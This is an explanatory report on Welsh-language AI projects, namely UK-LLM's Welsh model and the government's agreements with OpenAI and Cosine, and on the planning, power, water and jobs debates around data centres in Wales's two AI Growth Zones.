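The largest public project is UK-LLM, led by University College London (UCL). It began in 2023 as BritLLM and had released two models for UK languages before the Welsh one. UCL, Bangor and NVIDIA announced the Welsh model in September 2025, with an endorsement from Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister. The model was meant to reason in Welsh and English, for use in health, education and legal services.

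The team started with two NVIDIA models that were already capable in English, Llama Nemotron Super (49 billion parameters) and Nemotron Nano (9 billion). The team then trained them further in Welsh, a step called post-training.

For that, the team needed far more Welsh text than anyone had collected. It took the datasets that NVIDIA publishes and uses to teach its own models to follow instructions and reason, and translated more than 30 million entries from English into Welsh. It did this with two language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then added the Welsh data from its earlier work. Some of the computing ran on NVIDIA's cloud service and the rest on hundreds of NVIDIA chips in Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the UK Government funded with £225 million.

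If DeepSeek-R1 regularly gets a mutation wrong when translating the training data, the new model will learn the mistake from thousands of examples. It may also learn Welsh that is grammatical but follows English word order and idiom too closely. Bangor's main job was to catch such problems. Gruffudd Prys, who heads the Language Technologies Unit, and his colleagues helped to verify the translated data and assessed how the model handled mutations. They can only have read a small fraction of the 30 million entries.

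The team took more care over its tests, which people translated by hand and Bangor's staff helped to check. This stops the translation models' errors in the training data from being repeated in the tests. But the launch announcement gave no scores. Bangor University called the model "highly successful" when it welcomed the AI Growth Zone in north Wales, again without figures. The description of how the team built the model is good evidence of a serious effort, but a council choosing a chatbot would need to see test results.

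The partners describe UK-LLM as "sovereign" AI, meaning AI under national control. It uses a British supercomputer and British linguistic expertise, but the base models and both translators are foreign. Their developers publish them for download, so the team can keep using its copies regardless of what those companies do later. The team also planned to release the Welsh model and its data for public bodies and businesses to use, and the British cloud company Nscale was to offer access online. Prys argued that this openness could determine whether people use the technology at all.

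### The agreements with OpenAI and Cosine

The Welsh Government has tried to persuade companies to improve their models instead of building its own. Jeremy Miles, then the minister for the economy and the Welsh language, announced a data partnership with OpenAI in June 2024. Peters (2026), in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*, compared it with the new government's agreement with Cosine, a London AI company, announced in September 2026.

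| | OpenAI, 2024 | Cosine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT | Lumen |
| What the government gives | Welsh-language resources and software components that it has funded | Directions to publicly available data and resources |
| Stated aim | Better Welsh in AI models, and open data archives for researchers | Better understanding and processing of Welsh by Lumen |
| Known result | Transcripts of Welsh handwriting | Too early to judge |

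The Welsh Government's partnership with OpenAI has been more modest than *ChatGPT learns Welsh* (2024), published by the government, promised. The government shared its resources with OpenAI but also released them free to everyone, so OpenAI got little that its competitors couldn't also get. The only joint project the government has described used OpenAI's technology to transcribe handwritten Welsh for the National Library of Wales. The transcripts are public and should help historians, but they don't show whether the partnership improved ChatGPT's Welsh. The government's summary of the work doesn't compare ChatGPT's Welsh before and after.

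The Cosine agreement seems more limited than Nation.Cymru described. On its updates page, the Welsh Government says only that it will "signpost" Cosine to material that is already public. Anyone can use that material without an agreement, so Cosine mainly gains help in finding it.

Cosine's main customers are also outside Welsh education. Its *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026), published three months before the agreement, describes a model for defence, finance and other regulated industries, and does not mention Welsh. Cosine is enlarging an existing model with 500,000 hours of chip time on Isambard-AI, equal to 1,000 chips running for three weeks. It planned to use about a third of that time for software engineering and the rest for work such as cybersecurity, money-laundering checks and clinical trials. It aimed to finish in late 2026.

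Customers will be able to run Lumen Sovereign on their own computers, without an internet connection. If its Welsh turns out to be good, a Welsh health board could use it on confidential notes without sending them to an outside company.

### Disputes

**Public data and private firms.** Taxpayers fund the translators who produce bilingual text and the researchers who organise it, and companies then use it in products they sell back to the public sector. Locai's use of Bangor's texts shows how easily this can happen. The argument for sharing is that without it, companies will release models with poor Welsh and people will switch to English. Bangor also benefits from openness, since its own models depend on ones that Meta and others gave away. Sharing seems right, because a company's use of the data takes nothing away from anyone else. The government could still ask for more in return, such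 as published test results in Welsh, but it has not said that either agreement requires them.

**Errors in official Welsh.** Public notices contained bad Welsh before chatbots existed. In 2008 Swansea council emailed a translator for the Welsh text of a road sign, then printed the automatic reply on the sign, which said that the translator was out of the office. Nobody who handled the sign could read the Welsh. AI makes that kind of error less likely, but it makes subtler errors more likely because its Welsh looks fluent to someone who doesn't speak the language.

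Supporters answer that AI lets small organisations publish in Welsh what they would otherwise publish only in English. That is a fair argument for a village club's newsletter, but a weaker one for a hospital leaflet about medicine doses. The Welsh Language Commissioner confirmed in July 2025 that an organisation's Welsh-language duties still apply when it uses AI, as Collins explained in *AI and the Welsh Language*. The organisation is therefore responsible for any bad Welsh the software produces, and it needs someone who can read Welsh to check the output.

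**Translators' jobs.** A public body that can get a free AI draft in seconds may buy fewer hours from translators, or pay them less to correct the draft than to translate from scratch. Cheaper translation could also create more work if public bodies begin to translate documents that they now leave in English. The overall effect will depend heavily on budgets. AI translation also relies on translators' work, because professional translations are the best Welsh training data. If public bodies replaced them with unchecked AI output, later models would be trained on the mistakes of earlier ones.

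**Daily use.** Good tools don't necessarily lead people to speak more Welsh. Bilingual transcription might encourage someone to speak Welsh in a meeting, since colleagues can follow the text. But instant translation makes it easier for a Welsh speaker to read everything in English, and for an employer to decide that it needn't hire Welsh speakers. Prys sees great potential for AI to help people learn Welsh and help fluent speakers improve. Drakeford called language "a people thing" when he introduced the current priorities.

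The government's figures mostly count what its projects have produced or how many people visited a website, so they don't settle the matter. For example, a Welsh-language map it funds had more than a million unique visits in 2025–26, but some of those visitors may already have spoken Welsh every day.

Welsh-language AI may most benefit people who have few Welsh speakers nearby. According to the Commission for Welsh-speaking Communities, 54.8% of Welsh speakers live in areas where a medium or low share of the population speaks the language. The commission recommended more opportunities to use Welsh outside school, including online. Newyddion S4C's *Llywodraeth Cymru'n derbyn argymhellion ar gynyddu defnydd y Gymraeg* reported that the government accepted all 31 of the commission's recommendations in November 2026, in full or in principle, but did not say how much extra money it would provide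 or when it would act.

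## What are the two AI Growth Zones, and should Wales pause new data centres?

The computers that train and run AI models sit in data centres, buildings that house servers and the equipment to power and cool them. A data centre's IT load is the maximum electrical power available to its computing equipment. *Data centres in Wales* (Woodgate, 2026), a briefing for the Senedd's research service, cites the UK Government's estimate that Welsh data centres had a total IT load of 154 megawatts (MW) in 2024, second in Great Britain only to London's 1,048 MW. Several companies now want to build sites in Wales that would each exceed 154 MW.

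In November 2025 the UK Government announced two AI Growth Zones in Wales to speed up data centre projects. A year later the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales called on the Welsh Government to stop approving new data centres until it has national guidance for them.

### What zone status gives

To apply, a site needed access to at least 500 MW of power by 2030 and at least 100 acres of land ready for building by 2028. The UK Government's *AI Growth Zones to create thousands of jobs* listed the benefits for the areas it chose:

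- priority for whatever capacity is available on the electricity grid;
- large discounts on electricity bills, but only where a data centre would relieve pressure on the network, for example near surplus wind power;
- expert advice for councils from a £4.5 million planning team that covers the whole UK;
- £5 million per zone for local skills and to help businesses adopt AI.

Priority on the grid is probably the most valuable benefit. In May 2026 about 173 new data centres were waiting for a connection, and together they had asked for more than 100 gigawatts (GW), or 100,000 MW. The energy regulator, Ofgem, thought this was far more than the system could reasonably support. The other benefits are less certain or smaller. When the UK Government announced the north Wales zone, it did not say whether the zone would qualify for the discounts, and the government's faster planning approvals apply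 only in England. The £5 million for skills is 0.05% of the private investment the government expects in the south Wales zone.

### North Wales

The northern zone has two sites, Prosperity Parc on Anglesey and Trawsfynydd in Gwynedd. The consortium behind it includes the ferry company Stena Line, Anglesey's council and Bangor University. The zone had no investor when the UK Government announced it on 13 November 2025. The government expected a deal within months and construction after that, but in July 2026 Woodgate named no investor and still listed the Anglesey site as planned. Labour ministers in Wales gave no opening dates when a Senedd member asked for a timetable in January 2026. In their answer, the Senedd's *WQ98005 (e)* (2026), they repeated the UK Government's aim of securing investment by 2030.

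Prosperity Parc has a target capacity of 349 MW. Unless that figure leaves out the power for cooling, Trawsfynydd would have to supply the rest of the 500 MW a zone needs.

On the same day, the UK Government chose Wylfa, also on Anglesey, for the country's first small modular reactors, which are designed to be smaller and quicker to build than conventional nuclear reactors. The government plans to build three at first, and the site might hold eight. Ministers presented the reactors and the zone as complementary, but the reactors aren't expected to start supplying the grid until the mid-2030s, about five years after the zone is supposed to have its power. A data centre that opened on time would need other electricity until then.

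### South Wales

The UK Government announced the southern zone later the same month. It follows the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend, and the government expects it to bring £10 billion of investment, at least 5,000 jobs and more than 1 GW of capacity by the early 2030s.

Some of that investment was planned before the zone existed. In January 2025 Ruth Jones, a Labour MP for Newport, told the House of Commons that Vantage Data Centres planned to invest more than £12 billion across the UK, including in her constituency. She asked for a growth zone in south Wales to help (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

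Vantage's Newport campus will have 148 MW when it is complete. Microsoft is building a site of about 200 MW in a former radiator factory in the same city. Vantage also has permission for ten buildings at the old Ford engine plant in Bridgend, with a capacity of around 600 MW according to Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026). The three projects total about 950 MW, nearly all of the capacity expected from the zone. The zone may therefore attract fewer new projects than readers would expect from its headline figures, although faster grid connections could still affect how soon these three open.

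| Site | Planned capacity | Stage | In a zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity Parc, Anglesey | 349 MW | Planned | Yes, north |
| Trawsfynydd, Gwynedd | No public figure | Planned | Yes, north |
| Vantage, Newport | 148 MW | Partly built | On the southern corridor |
| Microsoft, Newport | About 200 MW | Under construction | On the southern corridor |
| Vantage, Bridgend | About 600 MW | Approved | On the southern corridor |
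| Cardiff East | About 150 MW | Called in by ministers | On the corridor, but formal status unclear |
| Pontyclun, near Cardiff | No public figure | Planned; residents object | On the corridor, but formal status unclear |

Most of these sites are larger than the average "hyperscale" data centre, the industry's term for its biggest type, which has an IT load of 20 to 100 MW. But none clearly meets both entry requirements for a zone on its own. Bridgend has enough land, at 150 acres, and would eventually exceed 500 MW, but not by 2030.

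### How much electricity is 1 GW?

All the power stations, wind farms and solar panels in Wales had a combined capacity of 7.9 GW in 2024, so a southern zone of 1 GW would equal about 13% of it. This percentage understates the zone's demand relative to Welsh generation, because wind and solar farms produce much less than their capacity over a year, while a busy data centre draws power day and night. But the zone would draw on the grid for the whole of Great Britain, so it would not have to depend on Welsh generation.

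A year's consumption is more informative. Data centres in Wales and south-west England together used 0.37 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, double the 2020 figure. A year has 8,760 hours, so the zone's annual use would be:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × average load = 8.76 TWh × average load

At an assumed average load of 70%, the 1 GW zone would use 6.1 TWh a year, nearly 17 times what the whole region's data centres used in 2024. The load could be much lower. Wales's 154 MW of data centres would have used 1.35 TWh in 2024 at full capacity, but the whole region used only 0.37 TWh, so Welsh data centres can't have averaged much more than 27% of their capacity. At that rate, the zone would use about 2.4 TWh a year, six and a half times the 2024 total. The International Energy Agency has pointed out that operators fill their buildings with servers gradually and often reserve more power than they need at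 first, so the lower figure is plausible for the early years.

Data centres accounted for about 1.1% of the electricity that Wales and south-west England took from the grid in 2024. If the zone were running at 70% and nothing else changed, their share would rise to roughly 16%. In Ireland, their share reached 23% in 2025. Ireland restricted new data centres around Dublin from 2021 until December 2025 because of the strain on its grid. Wales is far from Ireland's position today, but the plans for the south would bring it much closer.

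More electricity demand also makes climate targets harder to meet. The last Welsh Government wanted renewable generation to match Wales's electricity consumption by 2035, so every new data centre increases the number of wind and solar farms needed.

### Power and water at Bridgend

According to Vantage's plans for Bridgend, only about 20% of the development will be operating before 2032 because power is limited. That is about 120 MW of the planned 600 MW. If both Newport sites were also complete by then, the three main projects would have about 470 MW in total, less than half of what the UK Government expects by the "early 2030s". Growth Zone priority could bring the rest forward, but the target leaves little room for delay.

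The water suppliers told the developer that the network near the site has limited capacity to serve it. Under the plans, any necessary reinforcement of the public supply must be complete before anyone occupies a building. This protects existing customers from a shortage caused by the site, as long as the site's water needs are assessed correctly.

A data centre's water use depends heavily on its design and the local climate. Google's data centre in Dublin uses 400,000 litres a year, while one of its American sites uses 3.4 billion. AI chips run hot and usually need liquid cooling, but a closed-loop system reuses the same water, and Vantage expects cool Welsh air to provide much of the cooling at Newport. Labour ministers relied on similar assurances in the Senedd's *WQ98006 (e)* (2026), an answer about how Wales was preparing for the extra demand for water. They pointed to closed-loop cooling,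 the water companies' five-yearly plans and advice from their Strategic AI Advisory Group, but did not estimate how much water the new sites would use.

### Jobs

The UK Government forecast 3,450 jobs in the northern zone and at least 5,000 in the southern one. Both totals combine temporary construction jobs with permanent ones, and the government has not published the split. Its headline figure of nearly 6,500 for the north also includes the 3,000 workers needed at the peak of building the Wylfa reactors.

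A data centre needs few people once it is running. The developers of an approved site at Tremorfa in Cardiff expect 1,000 construction jobs and 200 permanent ones. If the southern zone had the same proportions, about 830 of its 5,000 jobs would be permanent. That estimate may be too high, because the campaign group Action to Protect Rural Scotland found that most data centres employ only 20 to 50 people permanently. American research found that data centres add local jobs, though fewer than the industry claims.

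The trade body techUK argues that staff numbers are a poor measure of data centres' value, which lies mainly in the businesses that use them. This is a reasonable case for having data centres in the UK, but a weaker one for having them in Bridgend or Anglesey, because a company in Manchester can use a server in Wales as easily as a local company can. The local benefits are mostly construction work, business rates, a small number of skilled posts and any benefits from the £5 million for skills.

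### Why planning is the Welsh lever

The UK Government controls grid connections and chose the zones, but planning is devolved, so a developer still needs permission from the council or from Welsh ministers. Welsh ministers also decide on power stations of 50 to 350 MW. This could become important if developers propose their own gas generators rather than wait for a grid connection, as the developers of around 100 proposed sites across the UK were considering in May 2026. Welsh policy opposes new fossil-fuel power stations that don't capture their emissions.

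Councils decide planning applications by following the development plan, unless other planning considerations outweigh it. The development plan consists of a national plan, Future Wales, and the council's own local plan. The other considerations include *Planning Policy Wales*, the government's general policy document. In July 2026 Woodgate found that Welsh national policy did not mention data centres, unlike policy in England and Scotland. Welsh councils therefore had no instruction to favour data centres, but they also had no national test for how much power or water the centres may use, or for the combined effect of several sites.

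UK policy has partly filled the gap. In 2024 the UK Government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water and energy. The designation concerns security and emergencies, but Cardiff's planning officers cited it in their reports on a data centre at Rover Way, which the council approved in March 2026.

Scotland has moved faster. *Progress on Data Centres in Scotland, but more work remains* (Arthur, 2026) reported that the Scottish Government had promised national planning guidance by the end of the year and would require an environmental impact assessment for every data centre above 50 MW. Councils must already notify ministers of such proposals. Arthur is a Labour MP and a critic of the Scottish Government, yet he called the promise a significant development. Every Welsh site in the table with a known capacity is well above 50 MW.

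### Cardiff East

The most contested plan is for a data centre on a 58-acre site that includes the old Cardiff East park and ride. Buses stopped serving the 900-space car park in 2023, when demand was low and the council was short of money, but residents described the service as a lifeline to the University Hospital of Wales. Opponents first petitioned the Senedd, which rejected the petition as a matter for the local authority.

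In September 2026, Welsh ministers issued a holding direction, which stops a council from granting permission while ministers consider whether to take over the decision (Molloy, 2026, *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene*). The council still put the application on its planning committee's agenda for November. By then it had drawn more individual objections than any other plan in the council's history, according to Shipton (2026, *Council accused of rushing controversial data centre plan*). Jo Stevens, the local Labour MP and a former Secretary of State for Wales, supported the scheme. Shipton (2026, *MP urged to reconsider her backing for controversial data centre*) thought she was the first elected politician to do so.

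Ministers called in the application less than 24 hours before the committee was due to meet, so they will decide it themselves. Shipton (2026), in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government*, described opponents celebrating a victory. The call-in delays the decision, but ministers could still approve the scheme. In Wales, a planning inspector normally examines a called-in application and reports to ministers before they decide.

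### The political argument

In May 2025 the Senedd's economy committee recommended that the Welsh Government set out how it would support any growth zones and deal with their higher use of energy and water. Labour ministers replied that data centres would bring new grid infrastructure that Wales might otherwise not get for many years, "if at all". The new lines and substations would benefit Wales only if they carry more power than the data centres use.

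In March 2026, when Plaid Cymru was in opposition, its member Llyr Gruffydd asked Labour's First Minister to outline a data-centre strategy, according to the Senedd's *Oral Questions tabled on 12/03/2026 for answer on 17/03/2026* (2026). Plaid is now in government and has to produce a strategy itself. Adam Price, the cabinet minister for enterprise, connectivity and energy, has told the Senedd that "we don't just want to host hard infrastructure" and that Wales must benefit from it. He favours AI in general. Cwmbran Life reported an earlier speech in which he warned that countries that miss a technological opportunity end up importing "somebody else's model".

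He accepts the zones and asks for better terms, but he has not said what those terms are. Responsibility is also divided, because planning belongs to Siân Gwenllian, the cabinet minister for local government, housing and planning (Groves, 2026, *Minister questioned on local government funding, rent protections, and asylum seekers*).

Labour's leading figures at Westminster want more data centres, within limits. Andy Burnham told one of the party's MPs in September that he "won't go as far as a moratorium", and called data centres a potential "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). The UK Chancellor, John Healey, supports building more to hold sensitive information but wants to avoid an American-style "free-for-all" (Corbett, 2026, *Healey keen for more UK data centres*). Zack Polanski, the Green Party leader, wants the UK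 Government to tighten planning rules because of the risk of water shortages (Thompson, 2026, *‘Slam the brakes’ on new data centres or risk water shortages*), but neither he nor the two Labour politicians can decide planning applications in Wales.

### The call for a pause

The Welsh Government appointed Derek Walker as Future Generations Commissioner in 2022. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 created the post and makes public bodies consider the long-term effects of their decisions, as the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* explained. The Act sets seven national goals. Supporters of a data centre can cite the goal of a prosperous Wales, while opponents can cite the goal of a resilient Wales with healthy ecosystems. The Commissioner can't block a development, but he can review how a public body applies the Act and make recommendations. The body must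 follow them or explain why it won't.

In November 2026 Walker called for a pause on approvals until national guidance and safeguards are in place (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). The call suggests that ministers had still not filled the gap in planning policy that Woodgate found in July.

Environmental groups support a pause but would end it on different conditions. Friends of the Earth was already running a petition in October, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, which calls for a plan explaining why Wales needs data centres and how many it can support within its climate and nature targets. CPRW, the Welsh countryside charity, wants a full assessment of data centres' collective environmental impact first, according to Shipton's *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* (2026). Guidance might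 take a few months, as Scotland's timetable suggests, but agreeing a national limit could take years.

It is also unclear which data centres the pause would cover. The headline of the Commissioner's announcement, Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, refers to AI data centres, while Shipton described a pause on all new data centres. Data centres have no formal definition, and one building can run both AI and ordinary cloud services, so a pause limited to AI would be hard to enforce.

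The case for a short pause is fairly strong. Each council considers only the application in front of it, but the strain on power and water comes from all the sites together. A pause on new approvals would also have little effect on the southern zone, because its three largest projects are already approved, under construction or open. The risk is greater in the north, where the zone still needed an investor in late 2025 and a moratorium with no end date could put one off. Ministers could reduce that risk by setting a deadline for the guidance.

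Ministers could instead keep calling in large applications one at a time, as they did in Cardiff. Each developer would get a decision, but without a national policy, ministers would have no clearer test to apply than the council had.
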